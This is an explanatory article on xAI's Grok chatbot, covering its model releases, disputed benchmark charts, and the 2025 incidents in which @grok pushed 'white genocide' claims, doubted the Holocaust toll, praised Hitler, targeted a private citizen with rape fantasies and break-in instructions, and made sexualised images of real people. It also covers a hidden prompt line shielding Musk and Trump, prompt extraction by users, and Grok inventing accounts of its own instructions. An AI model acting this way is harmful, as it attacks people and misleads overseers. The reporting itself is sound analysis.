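# Grok: its models since 2023 and the controversies over what it said

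## What is Grok, and which models has xAI released?

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023 with eleven researchers. The name also refers to the family of large language models that run the chatbot. People can use Grok on its own website and app, in Tesla cars, and on the social network X, where an automated account, @grok, publicly replies to users who tag it. Grok drew considerable attention for three episodes in 2025. In May, @grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In July, it praised Adolf Hitler, and later that month users noticed the new Grok 4 model looking up Musk's opinions before answering political questions.

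Musk helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be "politically correct", and that he would build "a maximum truth-seeking AI". He called it TruthGPT then, but by the preview on 3 November 2023 its name was Grok, after a verb that the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for deep, intuitive understanding. xAI gave the preview to a limited group of paying X subscribers and called it "the best we could do with 2 months of training". The company promised that Grok would be witty, have a rebellious streak and be willing to answer almost anything. It has been marketed as truth-seeking ever since. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that when Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, Musk again presented it as "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors.

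In March 2025 xAI bought X Corp., putting Grok and the network it posts on under one owner. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026 at a valuation of $250 billion. By the end of March, all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left. The company became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceXSI (for "SpaceX Super Intelligence") in October, after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Its recent documents carry these later names.

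### How Grok produces an answer

Every version of Grok is built on a trained neural network, the underlying model. It takes in text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using billions of numerical weights set during training. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes this training. The model first learns from a very large body of data drawn from the public internet, third parties, users and contractors, and material that xAI generates itself. Further rounds of training then reward some kinds of answer over others, using human ratings, problems with checkable solutions, and grades from other models.

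The developer puts a system prompt in front of the user's message. This prompt contains written instructions about tone, rules and available tools, and the model continues from the combined text. Changing one line of the system prompt can therefore alter every conversation at once, without retraining the model.

According to xAI, Grok 4's behavior depends considerably on its system prompt, which included the company's policy on refusing dangerous requests and instructions to be honest and avoid political bias. xAI measured this bias by asking paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. Another model then scored the difference in sentiment between the two answers from 0 to 1. Grok 4 averaged 0.36 with the prompt. xAI reports that the prompt "sharply" reduced the bias, but it published no score without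 the prompt, so the size of the effect is unknown. Whether a behavior comes from the prompt or the model's weights matters for the incidents of 2025, because a company can rewrite a prompt quickly, while changing the weights takes more training.

Grok can also search X and the web before it replies. The results become part of the model's input, so a post written an hour ago can affect an answer. Since early 2025, Grok has included reasoning models, which also generate intermediate steps. The displayed record of those steps and searches is called the reasoning trace. A trace is good evidence of what the model searched for but weaker evidence of why it gave a particular answer, because the trace is itself text that the model generated. Separate filters reject certain requests before they reach the model, including requests about biological and chemical weapons.

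Several of these parts depend on how a person reaches Grok. Replies from @grok appear publicly on X under X's own brand, while conversations in the app or on the website are private unless the user shares them. In both cases xAI writes the system prompt, and since May 2025 it has posted the prompts for its consumer products in a public GitHub repository. Customers who build Grok into their own software through the developer interface, or API, can write their own instructions, though xAI may add some too. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed safety reminder that the company places before the customer's instructions. For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Grok, the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested the app, the website and @grok as separate access points.

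Grok on X and Grok in the developer interface can even run on different models. In June 2026, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), a model with 0.5 trillion parameters was handling Grok's traffic on X while staff at Musk's companies tested one three times the size. Grok 4.5 launched for programmers on 8 July but didn't reach X until 22 July. We may therefore learn little about the Grok account on X from an outside test run through the developer interface on the same day.

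### The releases

| Model | Release | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | First version; open weights from March 2024 |
| Grok-1.5 | May 2024 | Accepts 128,000 tokens of text at once |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Image generation |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Reasoning mode; ten times Grok-2's training compute, by Musk's account |
| Grok 4 and 4 Heavy | July 2025 | Built-in tool use and live search |
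| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | Conversational style; fewer factual errors, by xAI's account |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | Single-agent and multi-agent modes |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | Reasoning and office work |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Programming, with training data from the code editor Cursor |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Longer tasks without supervision |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | Speed and price |

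Grok-1 is the version that outsiders can inspect most freely. xAI released its weights and architecture for anyone to download on 17 March 2024, according to the company's news index (SpaceXSI, *Grok Voice 3.0*, 2026). The model has 314 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) in a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only some of the network's parts. About a quarter of the parameters, or 79 billion, are active on any one token, so the model takes much less computing power to run than its full size suggests. xAI later released Grok 2.5 with limits on commercial use, and it has kept every model from Grok 3 onward closed.

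Later versions of Grok are not always larger. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says Musk told an investment conference in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which implies about 3 trillion for those two. Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion, and Musk gave a figure of 2.1 trillion for Grok 4.7, according to The Standard's prelaunch report, *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*.

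### What the benchmark claims are worth

xAI has launched nearly every model with a claim to lead the field or come close to it. The case of Grok 3 shows how much can hang on a detail of the scoring. In February 2025 xAI published a chart of results on AIME 2025, a set of problems from a hard American school mathematics contest. The reasoning version of Grok 3 stood above o3-mini-high, the strongest setting of a rival OpenAI model. An OpenAI employee pointed out that the chart included Grok 3's score under a method called consensus@64, and left out o3-mini-high's score under the same method. Consensus@64 means running each question 64 times and handing in the commonest answer.

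A hypothetical exam of 15 questions shows why this matters. Our model always gets the first five right. On each of the next five, it is right 40% of the time and gives many different wrong answers. On each of the last five, it is right 10% of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer.

- With one attempt per question, the expected score is 5 + 2 + 0.5 = 7.5 out of 15, or 50%.
- With 64 attempts and a vote, the right answer to each of the middle five turns up about 26 times and no single wrong answer comes near it, so the model collects all five. On the last five the trap wins every vote and the model gets nothing. The total is 10 out of 15, or 67%.

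The model is the same in both cases. A rival that scores 55% with one attempt would look worse on a chart beside that 67%, even though it is the better model when each gets a single attempt, which is how most people use a chatbot. Voting is a good technique, although it takes 64 times the computation, but a fair chart would use it for both models or for neither.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and called it the most intelligent model in the world. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reported that it scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of PhD-level questions, compared with 21.6% and 26.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 4 Heavy, which uses several agents to work on one problem, scored 44.4%. In independent testing by ARC Prize, a foundation that tests models on visual puzzles, Grok 4 scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, then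 the best result for a commercial model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured its speed at 73 tokens a second, compared with 374 for the fastest Gemini model.

Two of xAI's 2026 model cards report very different scores for rival models on SWE-Marathon, a test of programming jobs that can take hours. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 ranked Grok 4.5 first, with 29% of tasks completed, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 26% and Claude Fable 5 at 24%. A month later, SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 gave results from version 1.1 of the test. An outside firm, Abundant AI, had run these evaluations, with each rival working in its own maker's software. Grok 4.5 scored 29.4%, Opus 4.8 scored 48.8% and Fable 5 scored 45%.

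Grok 4.6's ranking also depends on which models it is compared with. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) includes a table that puts it first on GDPval-AA, a rating of professional work such as reports and spreadsheets, with 1753 points to 1741 for Fable 5 and 1728 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table omits Claude Opus 5, which has 1849 points in the model card. Still, the improvement over Grok 4.5 looks solid. On Artificial Analysis' general index, which combines nine benchmarks, Grok 4.6 scored 61, up from Grok 4.5's 56. That score ties it with GPT-5.6 Sol and puts it one point behind Fable 5.

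Grok 4.7, released on 21 September 2026, remains the newest full release. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that Musk said on 10 November that Grok 4.8 had entered reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training. He gave a rewrite of the company's training software as one reason for the wait. In early December several versions were still in beta. Grok 5 is due after Grok 4.8. The plan at the end of 2025 was to release it in the first quarter of 2026, and SpaceX said in its share-offering filing in May that it was in training. 新智元 reported that Musk said in November that Grok 4.8 could not beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but that he thought Grok 5 should, perhaps in another two or three months.

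### Model cards, and the use of OpenAI's models

xAI launched Grok 4 without a model card, which is a developer's report on how it tested a model, what the model can do and where it fails. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that other leading laboratories treat such a report as standard and that earlier versions of Grok had also lacked one. xAI's card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after the launch, so no card was available when users first found the model searching for Musk's views.

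xAI's record on model cards has been better since then, though uneven. Its cards for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 are dated the day each model launched, and the card for Grok Code Fast 1, a small programming model, is dated two days before launch. Grok 4.20 came out in February 2026, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is dated 7 April. Grok 4.3 also had a card, and Microsoft's *Grok 4.3* catalogue page refers customers to it. xAI again launched without a card when it released Grok 4.5. The trade publication Forkast criticised the omission, contrasting it with OpenAI's detailed report on GPT-5.6. xAI supplied a card six days after launch. It released the card for Grok 4.6 on launch day.

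A model's card may not cover the behaviour people are worried about. The Grok 4 card has the political-bias score described above, and the Grok 4.5 card has a section on "epistemic bias". The contents of the Grok 4.6 card list neither heading, though the card still includes tests of dishonesty and of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

xAI's published accounts of its training data also left something out. In April 2026, during the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, his lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Musk testified that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to develop Grok. The technique is distillation: a developer collects the answers of an existing model and trains a new one to imitate them, which is cheaper than learning the same abilities from scratch. Musk defended it as general practice among AI companies. The admission sits awkwardly with the pitch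 of 2023, since Musk had offered Grok as the alternative to models whose training he considered politically slanted, and a model that learns from another's answers can pick up its habits along with its skills. There is no public estimate of how much of Grok came from OpenAI, or of which versions it affected. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, by then a SpaceX company, citing broken contracts by Musk's businesses. It lifted the restriction on 2 December.

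### The image tools

Grok has made pictures since August 2024, at first with Flux, a model from the German company Black Forest Labs, and from that December with xAI's own Aurora. Grok Imagine, which xAI added in July 2025, also makes short videos and has a "spicy" mode that permits nudity. In December 2025 and January 2026, users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it produced sexualised images of women and children, many of them as public replies on X. X first limited image generation through @grok to paying subscribers, but it stayed free on Grok's app and website. X then said it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations, and many lawsuits followed. Common Sense Media rated Grok's overall risk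 "Unacceptable" on 22 January 2026. Edser reported in *PC Gamer* that SpaceX, as it prepared to sell shares that spring, listed the spicy mode among the risks to its business.

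## Why did Grok bring up "white genocide" in May 2025?

xAI said that someone had changed @grok's system prompt without permission. It had given a similar explanation three months earlier, after users caught Grok 3 following an instruction that shielded Musk and Donald Trump.

### The February precedent

Within a week of Grok 3's release on 17 February 2025, X users found a line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". One user found it by asking Grok to "print out all instructions" it followed when answering a question of this kind, according to *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk "Spread Misinformation"* (Jackson, 2025). Others turned on the reasoning trace. A news report excerpted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) says the instruction appeared there, though Grok still called Musk a "notable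 contender" for the biggest source of disinformation on X. The instruction told the model to ignore search results that would support one particular answer, but didn't tell it what to answer.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed that the line was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports his explanation that an employee had added it without asking anyone, believing it would help, and that xAI removed it as soon as users complained. He said that Musk "was not involved at any point" and that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin considered the episode a success for openness because users had been able to read the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) pointed out that the same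 prompt told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin answered that this instruction only kept the text from appearing in replies by accident.

Babuschkin's account left it unclear whether anyone checked such edits. VentureBeat reported that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review. Babuschkin's posts describe an employee who consulted nobody, but The Decoder reported that a review had taken place and missed the change. xAI did have a review process for prompts by May, since the company said someone had bypassed it.

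### The replies of 14 May

xAI puts the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, 14 May 2025. That day a baseball podcast asked @grok for the statistics of the Baltimore shortstop Gunnar Henderson. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* quotes the reply, which gave a figure for Henderson's season and then moved on to attacks on white farmers in South Africa. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about "white genocide" too. A question about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service set off the same subject, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Some users told Grok that it had gone off topic. It apologized and went straight back to South Africa.

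The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before posting its statement late on Thursday.

The "white genocide" claim holds that white South Africans, especially farmers, are the victims of a deliberate campaign of killing. White farmers do face violence, but South Africa has one of the world's highest murder rates and it affects every group, as SAN's *Musk's Grok giving unsolicited comments about 'white genocide' in South Africa* notes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found no evidence that the country has sponsored or organized killings of white farmers. The South African government also rejects the claim. Musk, who was born in South Africa, has accused some of its politicians of "actively promoting white genocide". The subject was in the news that week because the first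 white South Africans Trump had accepted as refugees had arrived in the United States that Monday.

Grok had contradicted Musk on this point about a month earlier, replying to one of his posts that no trustworthy sources backed him. The new instruction, whatever it was, controlled the subject of Grok's replies much more reliably than their conclusion. Even on 14 May, the replies often did not endorse the claim. The Henderson reply ended by noting that mainstream analyses had found "no conclusive evidence of genocide". Another, to a question about a pitcher's pay, mentioned that a South African court had called the narrative "imagined".

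### How well the evidence supports xAI's explanation

In the statement, which IT-Online reproduced almost in full, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account on X. The company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which violated its internal policies, and that whoever made it had bypassed the review process for prompt edits.

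Outside specialists had reached the same view of the mechanism before xAI commented. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that the irrelevance of the replies pointed to the system prompt, which reaches every conversation. A more careful change to the model's weights would have taken longer and affected only questions related to South Africa. Golbeck noticed that the replies kept making nearly identical points, although a chatbot's wording normally varies from one run to the next. In The Star's *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with South Africa's racial politics?* (2025), she concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and made a mistake, so that it came up far more often than intended.

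Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt, but he told 404 Media that xAI might instead have fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on a small set of new examples, and overdone it, so that Grok applied the new pattern everywhere. Another possibility was that xAI had amplified a concept inside the network. Anthropic had done this openly in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration model that worked the Golden Gate Bridge into unrelated answers. As Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* explains, Anthropic first had to find the parts of the network that represented the bridge and then strengthen them. Both methods take far more preparation than typing a sentence into a prompt. xAI's confirmation, the sudden start, the repetition and the quick repair leave little reason to doubt that a prompt edit caused the replies.

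The only evidence that the edit was unauthorized is xAI's own statement. Observers noticed at once that Grok had taken up one of Musk's favorite subjects, and Riedl said he "wouldn't put it past certain individuals" to demand such a change, but this is only suspicion. Musk's interest in the subject might have led him to ask for the edit, or it might equally have led an employee to make it to please him. In February Babuschkin had said outright that Musk was not involved, but the May statement contains no such denial.

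xAI did not name the person or publish the wording of the edit. It also didn't say how one person could get so far into a live product unnoticed, as heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* observed, or what happened to the staff involved. Several reports, among them *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, say that an employee made the change. xAI only implied this, by promising to make sure that employees could not edit the prompt without review.

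### Grok's account of its own instructions

*Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that Grok told users it had been instructed to treat the "white genocide" story as true and to work it into its answers "even if the query is unrelated". Grok also gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the change. But when CNBC asked Grok whether someone had programmed it to promote "white genocide", it answered no.

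A language model has no memory of anyone editing it and can only continue the text it is given. If an instruction is in the prompt, the model can copy it out, which is how one user found the February line. If the instruction isn't there, a leading question can still get the model to make one up, and the reader can't tell it from a real one by looking at it. On 14 May, many people on X were guessing that xAI had told Grok to push the claim, and Grok could have found those posts because it can search X.

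The February line was credible because Babuschkin confirmed it. Getting identical wording in many separate conversations would also have helped. In May, xAI confirmed that someone had changed the prompt, but it never confirmed the text that Grok produced. That text would explain the replies well, which is a point in its favor, but we'd expect the same if Grok had made it up to explain them.

### The Holocaust replies

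On Thursday, 15 May, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok attributed the figure of six million to "mainstream sources" but said it was skeptical of it without primary evidence because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also condemned the genocide. Ample evidence supports the figure, including Nazi records and survivors' testimony. *Grok says it's 'skeptical' about Holocaust death toll, then blames 'programming error'* (Ha, 2025) notes that the US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes grossly minimizing the number of victims.

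The widely reported explanation for Grok's Holocaust denial came from Grok itself. On Friday it blamed "a May 14, 2025, programming error" and an unauthorized change that had made it question mainstream narratives. In a reply quoted by Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025), it added that the problem "was corrected by May 15". xAI's statement about the 14 May change was already public, so Grok could have taken the date and the word "unauthorized" from it. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* attributes the explanation to xAI, but The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the Holocaust denial was connected to the change.

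The timing makes the connection to the Holocaust reply doubtful. That reply came a day after the "white genocide" replies had stopped on Wednesday, presumably because xAI had restored the old prompt, though part of the edit may have survived the first repair. The Decoder thought a side effect possible, since Grok had reportedly received instructions to distrust mainstream narratives, but the evidence for those instructions was again Grok's own statements. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the prompts xAI published that week described Grok as "extremely skeptical". This could be a simpler explanation, since an instruction to be skeptical could produce doubts about a well-established death toll without any rogue edit. By 21 May Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources.

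French authorities took action over a different reply from November 2025, in which Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus". The Paris prosecutor's office added the post to an existing cybercrime investigation of X and told the Associated Press that it would examine how the AI functioned. Several ministers reported Grok's posts to the prosecutor, and two rights groups filed a criminal complaint. French investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026, DW reported, and Musk failed to appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May, the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, X Corp. and xAI under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Johanna Brousse, who heads the office's cybercrime section,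 called for the same step against Musk in a book announced that August, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026).

### The three remedies

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from editing them without review, and to set up a team that would watch Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI kept the first promise at once by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, which few other large AI companies did at the time. heise found mostly technical instructions in the files and no sign of political influence, though that reading is generous if the phrase "extremely skeptical" counts as political. xAI's GitHub page still listed the repository in October 2025. In May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry on a site that tracks software projects, recorded that the repository had 4,135 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks.

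The public file and the live prompt are separate copies, so they can differ. In July 2025 the software developer Simon Willison described xAI's way of updating the repository as a manual process that was "clearly not adequate for the job". Some of the wording that xAI blamed for that month's antisemitic replies had never appeared there. Willison wanted every new prompt to go into the repository automatically on deployment. Without that, the repository offers little protection against a repeat of the May incident, because someone who slips a line into the live prompt has no reason to post it on GitHub as well.

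xAI did use the repository that July to share changes to Grok 4's prompts, as Willison also recorded. By April 2026, though, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. Either he had overlooked xAI's repository or he no longer thought it counted.

Outsiders can sometimes compare the two copies if they get hold of a live prompt. 404 Media later reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for its personas, including one that told the model to play "a crazy conspiracist". Asking the chatbot for its prompt is less reliable. Grok 4 Heavy did not show its prompt when asked in July 2025, although Willison said this might be a fault in the interface.

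Even an exact copy of the prompt would not show the rest of the system. In April 2025 The Decoder asked Grok 2 and Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X. Both had stopped naming Musk and Trump, however the question was phrased, yet xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other hidden control. New search results might also explain part of the shift. When someone asked xAI to disclose such controls too, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

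The other two promises are harder to check from outside. xAI did not say who would approve prompt edits, whether the rule would bind senior staff, or how many people would monitor Grok. Platformer called the monitoring team a rare investment by Musk in trust and safety, "assuming xAI actually follows through". The Auschwitz reply six months later is some evidence of how well the monitoring worked. The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reported that the post was still visible on X on the Wednesday evening and had a million views.

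## Why did Grok praise Hitler in July 2025?

Less than two months after xAI promised to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, @grok praised Hitler and abused Jews, politicians and a private citizen on X for much of a day. xAI said that a software update had restored old instructions to the account's system prompt, and that the underlying model was not involved. The evidence supports a faulty prompt, but it doesn't rule out that the model contributed.

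### From the announcement to the shutdown

On Friday, 4 July 2025, after weeks of complaining about Grok's politics, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over that weekend, xAI added two lines to the published system prompt, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The May version had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media (Fortune, 2025).

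Users saw a difference by Sunday, when Ha (2025) reported on Grok's new replies in *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'*. Grok told users that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". When a user suggested that a particular group was putting subversive themes into films, Grok answered that Jewish executives dominated the major studios.

xAI says the update that caused the trouble went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, 7 July, and that it switched @grok off about 16 hours later, at about 3:13 p.m. on Tuesday. It also says it noticed the bad replies on Tuesday morning, so the account stayed online for at least three hours after staff knew about them.

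@grok stopped replying in text and for a while answered only with pictures, then stopped posting those too, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). That evening the account announced that xAI was removing the "inappropriate posts". X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, resigned on Wednesday morning without giving a reason, and xAI launched Grok 4 that night. The apology and the technical explanation came early on Saturday, 12 July (still Friday night in California).

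### The posts of 8 July

One thread began with an X account named Cindy Steinberg, apparently created by a troll, that had called the children who died in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". @grok claimed that a woman in a screenshot was the account's owner, though NPR found a 2021 TikTok video that looks like the screenshot's source. @grok then commented on the Jewish surname with "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with "this problem", @grok named Hitler. In another reply, which Czopek quotes, it recommended rounding people up and putting them in camps. Users told @grok that it had identified the wrong woman. CBS News reported that @grok admitted this several times but then kept talking about Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation.

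@grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after the armored Hitler whom players fight in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it a bit of a stretch to say that Grok had proclaimed itself MechaHitler, because a user had pushed it to choose between that name and an antisemitic alternative. But he didn't think this was much of a trick, and he doubted any other chatbot would have fallen for it. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers told Musk on 21 July that @grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

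In Polish, @grok called Prime Minister Donald Tusk a traitor and made sexual insults about him and his wife. Notes from Poland reported that one of these posts had more than 880,000 views before it was deleted. Some of the abuse echoed the main opposition party's attacks on Tusk, but @grok also insulted a former prime minister from that party. Turkish authorities objected to insults against President Erdogan, the country's founder Atatürk, and religious values.

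Grok also wrote violent rape fantasies about Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and political analyst, and instructions for breaking into his home, all at users' request. He counted hundreds of such replies by the end of the day. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025) also reports that Grok used to refuse these requests. When Stancil asked what had changed in the previous two days, Grok replied that "Elon's recent tweaks" had loosened its filters. As in May, this could have been a guess based on posts on X.

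Mowshowitz warned that the circulating examples were the worst that many users could get after many attempts. A post can also contain invisible instructions to Grok, so a screenshot may not show all the text Grok received. @grok still gave ordinary answers on other subjects that week, including some critical of Trump.

### Old instructions and three bad lines

xAI placed the fault in code "upstream" of @grok, meaning software that prepares the input before the model sees it. The update of 7 July brought back deprecated code, the programmers' term for code that is obsolete but that nobody has deleted. This code added eleven old instructions to the prompt. Most look harmless, such as replying in the language of the post or making clear when an answer is a guess.

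To find the harmful ones, xAI ran ablations. In a test of this kind, engineers take out one instruction, give the model the same posts again and see whether the bad replies stop. The company blamed three lines:

- Grok should be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should answer "just like a human", keep the exchange engaging and avoid repeating what the post already contained.

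If a thread is full of jokes about Jewish surnames and Grok is instructed to match its tone, Grok is likely to add another. The instruction not to repeat the post may have made this more likely, since Grok had to add something new. Each reply also became part of the thread that Grok read before writing the next one. xAI concluded that those lines of the prompt had led @grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

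Musk had given a shorter version on 9 July, when he said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. This fits the Stancil posts well, and it also fits the Tusk post that Grok wrote when asked for a story in the style of a gangster film.

xAI's explanation of the three lines focuses on earlier posts in the same thread, and it fits the Steinberg thread less well. The historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok, according to a news report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He pointed out that Grok itself had introduced the bigotry in one of the most widely shared examples, and that several users had argued against it. @grok also searches X, so it may have found extremist posts elsewhere. Several users noted that it seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts, according to CBS News.

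The update that xAI blames also can't explain the Sunday replies, because Grok was already generalizing about Jewish executives on 6 July, more than a day before that update. That reply was much milder than what followed, and it answered a leading question. Still, something had changed Grok's answers before the update restored the old code, and xAI's statement doesn't discuss it.

### The instructions that nobody could see

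While @grok was still posting on 8 July, outsiders searched xAI's prompt repository on GitHub for the cause and found the two lines added over the weekend. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* reports that xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line late that day, which made that line look even more like the cause. Simon Willison also named both lines as his "best guess" in a blog entry of 10 July, now collected under *14 posts tagged "grok"*.

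Two days later he added a correction, because xAI had blamed a different set of instructions, and the line about offending politically correct people had never been in the repository. At least one of the other restored instructions told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", wording that Techyes had reported from the prompts published in May. So people who trusted the repository on 8 July could see part of the old wording in its history, but not that xAI's software was adding it to the live prompt.

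xAI's ablations are therefore the main evidence for which lines mattered, and the company published only its conclusions. It did not release the test posts, the number of runs or the share of replies that were hateful with and without each line. It also described extensive testing before changes to @grok, including tests of the special prompt against the kinds of people who use X, but did not say whether anyone had run those tests on this update.

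### Was the prompt enough?

The programmer Ian Bicking thought it "very credulous" to blame a prompt. In a comment that Willison quoted, he wrote that other companies' models "can't be pushed into racism, Nazism, and ideating rape" by such a small change. Willison called this astute and added that, even if the prompt had set Grok off, the fact that it could do so suggested xAI took a looser approach to safety than its competitors. Mowshowitz had already said he was "very confident" that the published line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. All three were writing before xAI revealed the other lines, which are a more plausible trigger, and none of them reported a test.

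Testing the model with parts of the prompt removed can't settle their objection. Suppose the hateful replies required both a model that readily produced such material and an instruction that triggered it. Removing the instruction would stop the replies, but using a better-trained model might stop them too. Because xAI changed only the prompt, its tests could identify a bad instruction but couldn't show that the model was sound.

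Training could have contributed in several ways. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the toxic replies didn't surprise him, since language models are first trained on unfiltered online text. Musk had also asked X users in June for "politically incorrect" facts to train Grok on, and many of the replies were false. Mowshowitz suspected fine-tuning and mentioned emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on other tasks too. Nobody outside xAI knows whether any such training had reached the model behind @grok by 8 July.

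The best independent evidence for xAI's explanation is that the trouble seems to have been limited to Grok's public account, @grok. Mowshowitz wrote that, by all reports, people using Grok privately got normal answers. If the public account and the private chats used the same model, the difference must have come from the prompt or the software around it. Stancil's experience also fits a sudden change after Sunday. However, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the update was probably a "soft launch" of Grok 4, which would mean that @grok used a different model from the private chats. She predicted in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* that a proper repair would need retraining.

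Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that @grok was back within days and refused users who wanted "MechaHitler" to return. Such a quick recovery favors the prompt explanation over Ringer's. The evidence is weaker because xAI launched Grok 4 while the account was offline, and the change of model could also have helped.

Outside researchers could help explain the July posts by testing the instructions xAI has released on several companies' models, but no such test seems to have been published. After the May incident, researchers got similar "white genocide" replies by putting their own instructions in front of ordinary questions, according to State of Digital Publishing. The New York Times tested how changes to Grok's prompts affected its political answers that summer. By 11 July, The Decoder reports, the updates had moved Grok's answers to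 the right on more than half of the questions, while its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. The Times was not trying to reproduce the Hitler posts, but its results show that prompts can have large effects.

An audit of an older model comes closer to Bicking's question. In November 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues asked six chatbots scripted questions about nine conspiracy theories (*Just Asking Questions*, 2025). They tested Grok-2 mini in its normal mode and in "Fun Mode", an edgier style that users could switch on. In normal mode, it often countered the theories with facts but also tended to present both sides as if they had similar merit. In Fun Mode, it presented both sides this way more consistently and often made light of the subject. Asked whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election, it joked about smoke and burnt toast and called the truth "elusive".

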